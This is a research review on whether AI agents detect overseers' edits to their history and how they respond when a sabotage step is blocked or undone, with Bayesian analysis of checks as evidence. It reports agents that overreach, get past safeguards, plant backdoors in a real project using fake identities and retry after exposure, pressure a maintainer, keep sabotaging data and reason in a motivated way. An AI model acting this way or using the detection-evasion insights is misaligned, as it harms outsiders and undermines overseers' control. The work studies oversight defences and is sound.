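Detection depends heavily on style, so it matters who wrote the replacement text. When the researchers had Opus 4.5 write the insertions, with five of its own normal responses as a guide, its detection rates fell from 34%, 35% and 9% to 6%, 0% and 0%. If an overseer has the same model redo a step, the model really did write the new text, so it would be harder for the agent to recognise as a replacement than a correction by a human or another model.

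The wording of the question also made a large difference. With the strongest prompting, Opus 4.5 detected 95% of the insertions in its reasoning. But outsiders can't write into the hidden reasoning of closed models, so Wang and colleagues put a visible block of reasoning at the start of the reply. Opus 4.5 rarely produces such a block for a casual question. When it explained how it had detected these insertions, 97% of its explanations cited a structural oddity, mostly the marker that opens the block, so the 95% largely measures how well the model spots that marker.

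Fabricated earlier answers are closer to an edited step in an agent's history. On these, better prompting brought Opus 4.5 to 69–72% *balanced accuracy* (the average of its success rates on its own text and on inserted text). Guessing would give 50%.

Warning the model in advance raised detection by 24 to 28 percentage points, but it also made the model doubt genuine text. In the controls for the test with fabricated earlier answers, where nobody had inserted anything, the warning raised resistance from 1% to 12%. A saboteur that expects interference might likewise see it where there is none and redo parts of its work that nobody had touched.

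### Longer transcripts

In a test closer to the attack, Wang and colleagues also took 500 synthetic transcripts in which an AI agent does something seriously wrong, such as sabotaging research, and cut each off late in the misconduct. A model continued the transcript as though the earlier actions were its own, and the researchers asked whether it had written them. In 88% of cases, Opus 4.5 said it had not.

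This test had no control, because the researchers had no transcripts of Opus 4.5 itself behaving that badly. The 88% could mean that Opus 4.5 recognised that it hadn't written the transcripts, or that it disowns any misconduct, including its own.

The researchers had six models work on 50 programming tasks, then asked each model which of the resulting transcripts, all harmless, were its own. Claude Opus 4.6 denied producing nearly all of them, including most of its own successful ones. This gives some reason for caution, because a model that denies nearly everything would score well on any test that contained only other models' transcripts.

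The answers also changed with the wording of the question. The table gives balanced accuracy on the programming transcripts for four of the models Wang and colleagues tested.

| Model | Plain question about insertion | Insertion not mentioned | Model reasons before answering | Question lists signs to look for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 80% | 54% | 52% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 54% | 53% | 78% | 86% |
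| GPT-5.2 | 41% | 42% | 55% | 58% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 57% | 55% | 49% | 46% |

The ranking changed on ordinary chats, where GPT-5.2 reached 74% with the plain question, and Opus 4.5 was close to chance. If these models could generally recognize their own words, their accuracy should not vary this much from one test to another.

One misleading cue is success, since some models claimed successful work as their own more readily than failed work. Gemini 2.5 Pro, when shown a bug fix by Claude Sonnet 4.5 that had passed its tests, replied, "I remember the whole thinking process."

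The other cue came from the testing software, which added tags to messages that GPT-5.2 had written. A person viewing the transcript could not see the tags, but Opus 4.5 received them and sometimes cited them as evidence. On chat transcripts, its attribution rate was 34% with the tags and 10% without. On programming transcripts, the rate was lower with the tags than without, but the difference was smaller.

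An overseer who edits an agent's history could accidentally leave similar traces. The conversation might look seamless on screen but still contain a marker that the model can read, so the overseer would have to inspect the raw text the model receives.

A separate test measured how often models mention tampering without being asked, which the figures above do not cover. In it, 14 models continued conversations, and in most of them the researchers had replaced one earlier message. Fewer than 1% of each model's replies mentioned tampering. Yet when the researchers asked directly for a suspicion score, Opus 4.6 gave a replaced message a higher score than an original one about 80% of the time. The low rate of unprompted mentions is only partly reassuring, because an agent hiding a plan would have good reason not to mention what it had noticed.

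### Recognition or disapproval

A model may disown a passage because it objects to the content. Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim (2026) studied this in *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?*, using ten open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. They wrote the openings of harmful answers as if the models had written them, let the models continue, and then asked, "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?" Among answers where the inserted opening had changed whether the model refused, the models still claimed 25.3% as intended.

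The researchers compared this with how often each model claimed answers that nobody had interfered with. The difference between the two rates is a better measure of recognition because it corrects for models that claim every answer or none. It was largest for Qwen3-14B, at 74 percentage points, and small or negative for models with 3 and 4 billion parameters.

When asked instead whether anyone had tampered with the response, three of the Qwen models, including Qwen3-14B, almost always said no, whether or not anything had been inserted. So the same model could disown an answer when asked one question, yet deny that anyone had tampered with it when asked the other.

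Much of the apparent recognition depended on the models' tendency to refuse harmful requests. When Nguyen and colleagues suppressed an internal signal associated with refusal in six models, the difference fell to nearly zero in all of them. Suppressing random signals also reduced it in some models, so refusal may not be the whole explanation. Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B showed almost no recognition of harmless insertions, whereas two Gemma models recognised them at least as well as harmful ones.

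In the warehouse, by contrast, the agent's original step was harmful and the overseer's replacement is harmless. A model that disowns text only when the text is objectionable would not disown the corrected version of B.

A model does not always suspect another author, even when the text is strongly objectionable. Wang and colleagues repeated their preference test with questions about ethics and about statements such as a desire for power. Opus 4.5's resistance to insertions in its reasoning rose from 49% to 87%, but its balanced accuracy in detecting them fell from 67% to 53%. It attributed the insertions to the question or its own mistake, and almost never to another author.

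### Steps that are no longer there

All of these tests insert text, but removing an agent's earlier step may involve only deleting text. The model then has no unfamiliar style to notice or position to disagree with, so it has to infer the missing step from what is left.

In *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave four open reasoning models (GPT-OSS-120B, Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3-235B) questions in science, mathematics and other subjects. They altered half of the models' chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes before its answer), warned the models that this might have happened, and asked whether it had.

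Accuracy was usually only a little above the 50% expected from guessing, and the difference was often not statistically significant. Even when the whole second half of a chain was deleted, most results on two of the three sets of questions were not significantly better than guessing. Without a warning, the models did no better than guessing.

Napa and colleagues then tried an easier task, in which they altered every chain by a single step, told the model what kind of change they had made, and asked where it was. The models located between 42.5% and 89.5% of inserted steps that were irrelevant to the problem. Accuracy was in the low single digits for both deleted and reworded steps, about what guessing would give in a chain of roughly 30 steps.

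Any careful reader would notice an irrelevant step. The models were also about as good at finding changes in other models' reasoning as in their own, which suggests that they looked for anything unusual rather than comparing the text with a sense of how they themselves think.

An agent might find it even harder to notice that part of its attack has been deleted than to notice a missing step in a mathematical argument. Removing a step from an argument can leave a later line unsupported, but part B of the attack contributes nothing to the agent's assigned work, so the honest steps around it should still make sense without it. The agent's efforts to keep B separate from its assigned work would also hide the gap from the agent itself.

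A saboteur that still has its plan in context can check the record against the plan instead of searching for a break in the argument. The models Napa and colleagues tested had no plan to check against. Their result applies best to an agent that has lost both the plan and the step, and such an agent has little reason to search.

### A disturbance without an explanation

A model can react to an edit without being able to say what happened. *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (Cetoli, 2026) tested 19 open models by replacing the word "the" with an unrelated word, such as "scarf", whenever a model produced it while writing an answer. The model then had to continue from the altered text. Each model went through 10,100 trials, one for each combination of 100 factual questions and 101 replacement words or phrases.

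Cetoli measured the effect inside the model by *surprisal*, which is −ln p for a next word that the model gives probability p, so an unlikely word has a high surprisal. In all 19 models, the words after a replacement had a higher average surprisal than the words in an undisturbed answer to the same question. The rise was between 0.06 and 0.54, which means that the typical probability the models gave to the words they went on to write fell by between 6% and 42%.

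The visible reactions were less consistent. Depending on the model, 1% to 46% of replies included a remark that a word was out of place, and 62% to 97% became incoherent, repetitive or fixated on the substituted word. Models said that a word had been substituted in fewer than 0.1% of all replies. When a model offered an explanation, it usually blamed a typing error, a joke of its own or a slip by the user. One model apologised and wrote "My mistake!" after finding "Rowboat" in its answer about the days of the week.

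The rise in surprisal shows that the edit disturbed the models, but it doesn't show that they recognised interference. A stray "rowboat" would presumably make the next words harder to predict no matter who wrote the text. The models were also small enough to run on a single graphics processor, and other language models judged the replies. A more important limitation for removed steps is that every trial added an odd word, and a clean deletion might not cause the same disturbance.

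### Noticing a removal in practice

The agent in the warehouse can check its earlier steps much better by reading the files than by relying on its sense of authorship. If the context still records B, the agent can open the file and compare. It only has to decide to look, and needs none of the abilities that the preference questions or the altered chains of thought tested. A low prefill-awareness score is therefore no reason to think that an agent would overlook a change that an overseer reversed only in the files.

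The scores matter more when an overseer has edited the context as well. The direct evidence on deleted steps comes from the four models that Napa and colleagues tested, which almost never found the right place. Claude models can detect replaced steps, but their detection rates vary greatly with the style of the text and the question asked. An experimenter couldn't just use one of these rates as the error of the attacker's check, because the same model produced both the 9% for fabricated earlier answers and the 95% for altered reasoning.

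Newer closed models could do better than those Wang and colleagues tested, which included Claude models up to Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's models up to GPT-5.2. Pakhomov and colleagues were already using GPT-5.5. With many closed models, outsiders can't insert text as if the model had written it, and hidden reasoning is even harder to access, so the companies that run the models are best placed to repeat the tests. Nguyen and colleagues found that training could improve a model's answers about whether it had intended a response, but the improvement did not carry over to the question about tampering. The training also made most of the models more likely to go along with harmful openings.

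There is also a gap in the evidence on long tasks. Wang and colleagues asked about whole transcripts after the work had finished, and Pakhomov and colleagues let a new model take over from a frozen point. Neither study tested whether an agent would notice, hours later, that someone had quietly removed one step from its own long-running job. By then the agent would have more text that referred to the step, which might expose the removal, but its software might also have summarised the history and dropped those references.

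Unprompted suspicion is the hardest thing to measure, because asking a model whether someone has edited its work tells it that this is possible. Questions that didn't mention insertion generally produced poor results. None of these models had a hidden plan. An agent with one would have a reason to check without being asked, and its next actions would be the clearest sign that it had noticed an edit.

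## What agents do after a step is blocked or undone

An agent that finds B missing from the ordering system can abort, retry or adapt, but researchers have rarely observed that choice. Most of the evidence is about blocked steps. A blocked step never takes effect and usually produces an error message, so the agent learns of the failure immediately. If a step is undone after it takes effect, the agent first has to discover that it is gone. Evidence from blocked steps can therefore show how an agent responds once it knows a step has failed, but not whether it would check that its earlier steps survived.

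The agents also acted for different reasons. In the real incidents, they were mostly pursuing an assigned task by means nobody had authorised. In some experiments, they played a saboteur because a researcher told them to. None of the cases below clearly involves an agent that formed a harmful aim by itself, had a step blocked or undone, and then chose what to do next.

### Abort

OpenAI reports that its earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when they ran into a restriction. These models were doing ordinary work, so they were abandoning one approach to a task rather than an attack.

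An agent may stop because it treats the next step as wrong, or only because it can't find a way to take it. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for this difference in eight recent models in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. They ran the models through 100 simulated cybersecurity exercises, each with a target the model had permission to attack and an opening summary of earlier attempts that had failed. The researchers counted how often a model instead tried to deliver harmful code to outsiders, such as the maintainers of a public software project (the people who decide which changes it accepts). When a model held back, the researchers looked for the reason in its chain of thought.

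| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver harmful code to outsiders | Main reason it gave when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Outside the task, or harmful |
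| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Neither GPT-5.5 nor Claude Opus 5.5 ever tried to deliver the code, but GPT-5.5 mostly cited obstacles as its reason. The researchers suggest that the three models that mainly gave this reason, including GPT-5.5, might attack where it is easier. Similarly, an agent in the warehouse that leaves B alone because it has lost write access may remake B when the access returns. An agent that does so has only postponed the attack, though a log of its actions before then would look the same as if it had given up.

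All eight models were working on an assigned exercise, so the attacks were overreach rather than sabotage in the narrow sense. Järviniemi and colleagues call the models' stated reasons indicative, because models often gave a mixture of reasons. The low rates of the newer Anthropic models are also hard to interpret, since those models more often suspected an alignment test. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated, and it might behave differently on a system it believed was real.

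In *How Intervention History Changes AI Agent Sabotage on Subsequent Tasks*, Saeedi and Aghazadeh (2026) assigned models the role of saboteur. They found that knowledge of an earlier intervention sharply reduced later sabotage by one model and never increased the sabotage that survived oversight.

### Retry

AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August 2026, describes an agent that tried again after people caught its harmful code in a real software project. This happened in July, during a test. AISI had given seven models a cybersecurity challenge, such as finding a protected piece of data in a simulated network, and ran it 122 times. The agents had open internet access, and AISI had switched off the developers' filters against dangerous cyber activity.

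In 10 of the 122 runs, an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Claude Mythos 5 and 2 from a single run of GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took such action in nine of its 43 runs. Most of the 19 actions belonged to one sustained effort by one agent, so they were not independent.

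That agent proposed a change containing harmful code to a public project, and used fake identities to press the maintainer to accept it. According to The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026), the effort lasted 34 hours and went through three versions of the harmful code. The agent replaced each version after someone publicly identified it. The maintainer refused the change.

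The agent could easily check its work because the objections appeared publicly beneath its proposal. The objections didn't cut off its access, so it could keep trying until AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic. But each failure probably made the next attempt harder, since readers were now wary.

AISI concluded that the agent did all this to complete the challenge. The challenge was difficult, and in some runs an error in the instructions led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. The error doesn't fully explain the behaviour, because the agent acted the same way in other runs where it had everything it needed to solve the challenge as intended. Nobody had told the agent to attack outsiders or explicitly forbidden it from doing so. It caused the harm deliberately, but in pursuit of the goal AISI had set, so this was an extreme case of overreach.

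AISI does not say in its account what the agent did after the maintainer refused the code. It terminated all the runs within an hour of the security alert, which may have left the agent no time to respond.

Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Anthropic later replayed the run from one point in its transcript. Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of the replays, compared with 0–13% for three other models, so whether the attack began from that point depended heavily on which model was in control.

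Järviniemi and colleagues ran their own replays with simulated internet responses. They edited the summary from which Mythos 5 resumed work, inserting up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. With all 16 included, the model kept attacking in every run they observed. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in only 3 of 25 runs.

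Asking Mythos 5 what it thought of the attack would have misled anyone trying to predict its behavior. After about four of the additions, it usually said, when asked separately, that the attack would be harmful and outside the challenge, but it attacked anyway when it resumed the task. Five other models showed a similar gap between answers and actions, though its size depended on the exact question.

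*Repeated reversals.* A small blog experiment, *How Do AI Agents Handle a Traitor in Their Midst?*, is closer to the warehouse case because teammates reversed one agent's changes. Six agents running gpt-5.1-codex-mini worked together on a scientific study of random networks. One of them received a private briefing that presented five distortions of the results as scientific standards and told it to enforce them even if the coordinator objected.

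In one run, this agent was also the team's auditor, and it put the distortions into the other agents' simulation code. When teammates reversed the changes, it made them again, modifying the code at least six times in all. The final data were the version it had corrupted. In another run, the coordinator wrote a program to detect and reverse the agent's outputs, and the agent responded with a program that altered everyone else's outputs.

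The agent refused direct instructions to commit scientific fraud, so the experimenter had to trick it into playing an assigned role. It therefore persisted because it was obeying a false briefing. The evidence is also thin, since it comes from eleven runs (five of them controls without sabotage) of one model on one task.

Still, as the simple model of the attack would suggest, the reversals failed because the teammates could undo the agent's changes but didn't exclude it, so each reversal only delayed it. Another team did better by refusing to use the agent's work. When the agent ignored repeated orders to correct its simulation, the analyst left out the agent's data and the team submitted an incomplete study. The agent could keep its distorted data on disk, but the data no longer affected the result.

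### Adapt

The clearest examples of an agent adapting, rather than just repeating a step, come from a model that OpenAI designed to work unsupervised for long periods. In July 2026, OpenAI described two incidents from internal use in which this model kept going after a restriction had stopped its first approach.

One case happened during a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told the model to post its results only on Slack, a workplace messaging service, but the contest's rules asked for a submission on the public site GitHub. The model followed the contest's rules. It spent about an hour finding a way past a restriction meant to prevent outside access, then made the submission. Earlier models had given up on that part of the task.

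In the other incident, the model was trying to solve a problem and noticed that other systems had submitted successful solutions privately. It tried to obtain them. A safeguard blocked its first attempt, and the model got around it another way. It told the user what it was doing and why.

In both incidents, the model overreached while trying to finish its assigned work. In the contest it was following instructions, although the wrong ones. Its openness in the second case also makes a hidden aim unlikely.

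A less serious incident occurred when OpenAI, after adding new safeguards, replayed some of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. In one replay, the model noticed that a computing resource it had seen running was missing. It began exploring its user's other machines and tried unsuccessfully to enter some that belonged to other employees. OpenAI found no good reason for this. The incident shows that an agent can notice during ordinary work that something is missing and respond by searching well beyond its task, although the missing resource was not part of an attack.

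An agent can also try to persuade the people who rejected its work instead of changing the work. When someone publicly challenged the harmful code in the AISI incident, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered adopting a new identity. The Hacker News reports that it also denied the accusation and used a second account to vouch for its work. In the warehouse, the equivalent would be to persuade the reviewer to put B back.

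Anthropic (2026) describes a similar case outside a test. A maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used charting library, rejected a contribution from an autonomous agent. The agent then published a personal attack to pressure him into reversing the decision. Anthropic's account doesn't suggest that the contribution was harmful, so this too looks like overreach by an agent that treated a refusal as an obstacle.

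In the team experiment, the saboteur adapted in a milder way. When it was responsible for the analysis, the auditor complained that it was altering the data without documenting the change. The saboteur documented the alteration but kept it, and the auditor accepted this even though the data was still distorted.

A different agent can also continue a plan. During AISI's test, one agent left public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge and explaining how to reuse the accounts and materials it had left behind. Later agents found and used them. If another agent can pick up a plan from stored notes, ending the first agent's session may not stop an attack. However, these agents had all been assigned the same challenge, so each had its own reason to continue.

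### When the record already contains sabotage

When an agent decides whether to continue after its sabotage is removed, it will often still have its earlier harmful steps in context. Several experiments tested how a record of earlier harmful steps affects a model's next action, but none of them included removing the sabotage.

Kirk, Souly and colleagues, in *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, tested four Claude models as research agents inside an AI company. In the first test, the models had opportunities to sabotage safety research but were not prompted to, and none did. In the second, they took over trajectories in which sabotage had already begun. Claude Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage in 7% of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4%, Opus 4.6 in 3% and Opus 4.7 Preview in none.

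In most cases where Mythos Preview continued, its reasoning didn't match its output, which the researchers take as a sign of covert sabotage. This is the closest any of these studies comes to sabotage by a model that wasn't assigned a saboteur role. But the researchers had supplied the first steps, and the models seldom recognised that the history was not their own. A model might continue because it shares the apparent aim or because it is imitating the earlier steps. Opus 4.7 Preview also suspected unusually often that it was being tested, so its 0% is weaker evidence of restraint than it seems.

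The 7% is not an estimate of how often Mythos Preview would retry after a removal. After a removal, an agent could stop because someone may be watching, or act again because its plan is incomplete. The other 93% of cases were not aborted attempts either, because the model never adopted the aim in them.

Google DeepMind's Gram, an automated framework for testing how readily agents sabotage their work, produced a similarly low figure (Lindner, Krakovna and Farquhar, 2026). Gemini models misbehaved in about 2–3% of runs across 17 simulated scenarios that gave them an incentive for sabotage. Many of these cases came from overeagerness, including excessive role-play. When the researchers made the scenarios more realistic and removed nudges toward misbehaviour, the rate usually fell close to zero.

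Instructions can greatly change these rates. *History Anchors* (Rodríguez Salgado, 2026) gave 17 models 100 short written scenarios, each with a history of three harmful actions, such as buying a leaked exam paper and studying from it. The model then had to choose one of four next actions. Two were unsafe (continuing the harm or making it worse) and two were safe (stopping and notifying an authority, or pausing for a review).

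With neutral instructions, leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI chose an unsafe action at most 4% of the time. The rate was 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. When Rodríguez Salgado added one sentence telling the model to stay consistent with the strategy in its history, the same four models chose an unsafe action in 91–98% of scenarios.

The sentence had this effect only when earlier actions were harmful. When all three were safe, no model chose an unsafe action more than 8% of the time. With the sentence in place, GPT-5.5 chose an unsafe action at most 3% of the time after one harmful step, but 76% of the time after two. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's rate rose from 4% to 100% after one. Some smaller models changed little, including GPT-5.4 nano, which reached only 7% after three.

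A few models continued the harm without being told to. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did so in 76% of scenarios under neutral instructions. This fell to 47% when the options appeared in a different order, so part of the 76% reflects the model's preference for a position in the list.

These models were following an instruction about how to play a role rather than protecting a plan of their own. They also chose from a menu with their reasoning switched off, instead of carrying out a task with tools. The result still suggests a practical risk. A user may innocently ask an agent to carry on as before, and if the record contains earlier sabotage, this might lead even an agent with no harmful aim to restore a missing step.

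### Why aborted attacks are hardest to count

An agent that aborts leaves little evidence. In the warehouse example, it leaves only A. An agent that retries or adapts makes more changes, and each one gives an investigator another chance to notice the attack.

If investigators find continuing attacks more easily than abandoned ones, agents will look more persistent than they are. For example, suppose that 200 agents each lose part of their attack, and half of them give up. If investigators find 80 of the 100 continuing attacks but only 5 of the 100 abandoned ones, 94% of the attacks they know about will have continued, although the true figure is 50%.

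Real searches have this bias. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been instructed to attack targets in what they were told was a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. A first scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents and missed a fourth. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that were flagged.

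The larger scan found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity. It was a sensible way to look for attacks that had reached outside systems, but it would probably miss an agent that planned an attack and dropped it before leaving any sign of internet access.

Even with the complete transcript, investigators can't always tell whether an agent aborted its plan. It may have lost the plan when its software summarised the context, or it may be waiting for a better opportunity. It may also have stopped by chance, because a model can act differently each time it faces the same situation. OpenAI notes this about its own replays, which did not always reproduce the original misbehaviour.

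Researchers could allow for chance by running many copies of an agent from the same point and making the removal in only half of them. If 40% of the undisturbed copies carried on with the attack but only 10% of the others did, the removal would account for the 30-percentage-point difference. The copies would still have to run long enough to show whether they had abandoned the attack or only delayed it. This is rarely possible in a real incident, because a responsible overseer who discovers an attack shuts the agent down, as AISI did, before anyone can find out whether it would have given up.

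Tests can also leave out the option to abort. Both safe choices in *History Anchors* involved telling another person. The models could not choose to stop without telling anyone, which a saboteur that wanted to avoid discovery would be more likely to do.

### Persistence and hidden aims

Developers want agents to keep working when something goes wrong. An honest programming agent that finds its bug fix missing has good reason to restore it, because the user asked for it. A saboteur would also have reason to restore the fix, because doing the assigned work well helps it avoid suspicion. If both kinds of agent are about equally likely to persist, persistence does not help an observer tell them apart.

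An agent that deceives people may still be pursuing only its assigned task. The agent in AISI's test invented identities and concealed what it had done, but AISI regarded the deception as a by-product of trying to solve the challenge. A maintainer who receives harmful code needs protection from it whatever the agent's motive, but the deception doesn't show that the agent had a goal of its own that would last beyond the task.

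The agent's reasoning may not settle the question either. Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 often justified its attack with poor arguments that the target was simulated. For example, the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding tool, which the model took as a sign that the maintainer was an AI agent, although human developers use such tools too. All the clearly invalid arguments the researchers identified favored the conclusion that the target was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable. The researchers call this motivated reasoning and think the motive was probably to complete the task, but say this is difficult to establish.

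Persistence is more informative when the assigned task gives the agent no reason for it. The warehouse agent doesn't need B for its legitimate work, so it would need some other reason to remake B after it was removed. It could still be mistaken about what the work requires. The saboteur in the team experiment kept restoring harmful changes because it had been briefed that they were scientific standards.

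## Telling a hostile check from a routine one

The warehouse agent has to check whether B is missing before it can decide how to respond. But honest agents also check their own work constantly, with the same commands and on the same files, so a check alone is very weak evidence of sabotage. A removed change that comes back is better evidence, and a defender can see that only by following the agent's actions in order.

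### How often honest agents check

*Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* (Badertdinov and Golubev, 2026) analysed 143,209 trajectories from a benchmark of programming tasks drawn from recent activity in public software projects. They came from 125 configurations, each a combination of model, agent software and settings. A program sorted every tool call into a category, such as reading a file, editing one or running tests. The category closest to the attacker's check is *workspace inspection*, which covers three commands that show what has changed in a project tracked with Git, a version-control program.

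One comparison ran Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code and varied only the reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model thinks as it works. The agent inspected the workspace after its last edit to the program in 12.7% of runs at the lowest setting and 66.8% at the highest. The average run also grew from 31 actions to 54, and exploring and reading files accounted for more than half of the increase.

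A single Git command can display every change since the last saved version. An agent that reviews its latest edit this way may also learn whether its earlier edits survived, even if it wasn't trying to check them. The two percentages probably understate how often agents check, because reopening a file counts as reading, not as inspecting. The sorting program also makes mistakes. On a sample of 500 actions, its label for the type of action matched the consensus of six language models 82.4% of the time.

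Tests are even more common than inspections. In a sample of first attempts at programming requests, *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) found that agents ran tests in 99.7% of cases and the project's own test suite in 85.0%.

Developers often tell agents to run these checks. *PhysCodeGym* (2026), a benchmark in which agents write programs that reconstruct physical scenes, records the instructions given to Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, in its sessions. The instructions were to run tests proactively and do whatever was needed to make sure the task was complete. The benchmark's task text also includes a request for verification.

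*Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026) adds a review step to the agent's software. After the agent submits its work, the software inserts a message telling it to act as a hostile reviewer, reread every region it edited, fix any problems it finds, and then delete its temporary scripts. This can happen up to three times. The agent would be following instructions when it returned to its earlier changes, remade some of them and deleted files it had created, but this would look suspicious to someone who saw only the actions.

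Honest agents also undo and redo their own edits. *AgentLens* (2026), which reviews the trajectories of coding agents, includes a sample report on 32 conversations with Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. The agent reached formal verification in 23 of them, and its editing and testing were unstable enough that it repeatedly changed the code and then reverted the change.

Models differ in how much they check, so a single threshold for all of them is useless. In the same general-purpose agent software, GPT-5.6 Sol spent 11.4% of its actions inspecting the workspace and Claude Opus 5 spent 4.6%, though at different effort settings. Badertdinov and Golubev also compared 60 pairs of configurations that solved almost the same share of tasks. In every pair, the two agents differed measurably on at least two of six features of their work, such as how many actions they took or how often they ran tests.

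These habits are fairly stable. A profile of eight such features, computed on half the projects, correctly identified the same configuration among 111 candidates on the other half in 85.1% of attempts. Differences in the tasks may have made this easier. Even so, to judge whether an agent is checking unusually often, a defender should compare it with earlier runs of the same model, in the same software, at the same effort setting.

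### What forbidding checks would cost

A defender could try to disrupt the sabotage by forbidding agents to check their earlier work. In *CUA-SWE*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence of how this might hurt honest work. Their benchmark has 105 tasks in which an agent repairs software and can also operate the running program through screenshots, mouse and keyboard. They compared runs in which the agent verified its work again after the final edit with runs in which it didn't.

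| Type of task | Success with a check after the final edit | Success without one |
|---|---|---|
| Web | 45.8% | 5.7% |
| Games | 16.6% | 12.8% |
| Running and configuring services | 68.1% | 5.9% |
| Mobile apps | 83.7% | 10.6% |

These are associations, so the checks may not have caused the difference. An agent that runs out of time while still editing can't check its last edit and will probably fail anyway. A more capable model may also both check more and solve more. If checking caused the whole gap on web tasks, banning it would reduce success from 45.8% to 5.7% in the runs where agents now check. The true reduction is probably smaller, but these data aren't enough to estimate it.

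A check can reveal that a repair is incomplete. In one web task, agents had to fix how a graphics editor resized a selected object. GPT-6 Astra fixed the resizing, then dragged the object outside its frame and found that the editor lost the selection. It made a second edit, repeated the drag and passed the final tests. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 fixed only the resizing, and their repairs failed.

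Other results suggest that agents' checks are often poor. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* found that agents that ran the project's test suite did not clearly have fewer of what it calls silent misses, and neither did agents that ended on a passing test. In *FeatureArc* (2026), agents add features to a program in stages and build on their own earlier code. When a stage ended with the agent's own test passing, the new feature passed the benchmark's hidden tests only 52.7% of the time. After a failed stage, the figure was 24.5%.

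A ban on checks would also be hard to define, because an agent usually has to read a file to edit it. And honest agents need to find out when something has undone their work, since a false report of success lowered task completion in the AppWorld experiments. A ban would make every honest run more likely to fail in order to hinder a very small number of hostile ones.

### How much a check reveals

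Bayes' rule shows how far a check should raise a defender's suspicion. In terms of odds,

odds of sabotage after seeing a sign = odds before × (share of hostile runs with the sign ÷ share of honest runs with the sign).

Suppose that 1 run in 10,000 is sabotage, so the prior odds are 1 to 9,999, and that 90% of hostile runs include a check. For honest runs, the example uses the measured shares for Claude Opus 4.8 and counts all of those runs as honest and every workspace inspection as a check. The last row adds a second sign, in which a change that an overseer removed comes back in another form. Both shares for this sign are also assumed.

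| Sign | Hostile runs | Honest runs | Odds multiplied by | Probability of sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A check, at the highest effort | 90% (assumed) | 66.8% (measured) | 1.35 | 1 in 7,400 |
| A check, at the lowest effort | 90% (assumed) | 12.7% (measured) | 7.1 | 1 in 1,400 |
| A removed change returns in another form | 50% (assumed) | 0.5% (assumed) | 100 | 1 in 100 |

In a million runs at the highest effort, 90 of the 100 hostile agents would check, but so would about 668,000 honest ones. If a reviewer spent ten minutes on each run with a check, finding one hostile run would take more than 1,200 hours on average. At the lowest effort, a check is stronger evidence because fewer honest agents make one, but the reviewer would still need about 235 hours to find each hostile run.

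At the highest effort, the absence of a check is more informative than its presence. Only 10% of hostile runs would lack a check, compared with 33% of honest runs, so the absence of one reduces the odds of sabotage to about 30% of their original level. This is of little practical use when the original odds are already so low, and an attacker who knew that a missing check lowered suspicion could skip it.

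Reviewing only the runs in which a removed change comes back would reduce the work much further. About 50 hostile runs and 5,000 honest ones would meet this condition, so a reviewer would spend about 17 hours per hostile run found. A 1 in 100 chance that a run is hostile is far too low to justify accusing the agent of sabotage or shutting it down automatically, but it may justify a ten-minute review if the possible loss is large.

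Multiplying the factors for both signs would raise the probability to about 1 in 75 at the highest effort and 1 in 15 at the lowest. This is correct only if agents that restore a change are no more likely than others to have checked, both within hostile runs and within honest runs. But an agent usually has to notice that a change is missing before restoring it. If every agent that restored a change had checked first, the check would add no evidence, and the probability would stay at 1 in 100.

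### Why honest agents restore lost changes

The result depends heavily on the assumption that 0.5% of honest runs bring back a removed change in another form. If the rate were 5%, the probability of sabotage would fall to about 1 in 1,000, and if it were 0.05%, the probability would rise to 1 in 11.

Honest agents probably do this fairly often. A test may fail again once the change is gone, and agents usually have instructions to keep working until the tests pass. A developer may also undo a change so that the agent will try another implementation, as Cline's makers recommend. The agent then brings the change back in another form because the developer asked it to.

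A change can appear to be missing when it is still in place. In one development run described by Wang, Liang and colleagues, an agent changed how a program handled a list of recipients. Direct tests of the code confirmed that the change worked, but the program on the screen still behaved as before, which the agent attributed to an outdated copy of the application. An agent that relied only on what the screen showed might have made the change again, even though nobody had removed it.

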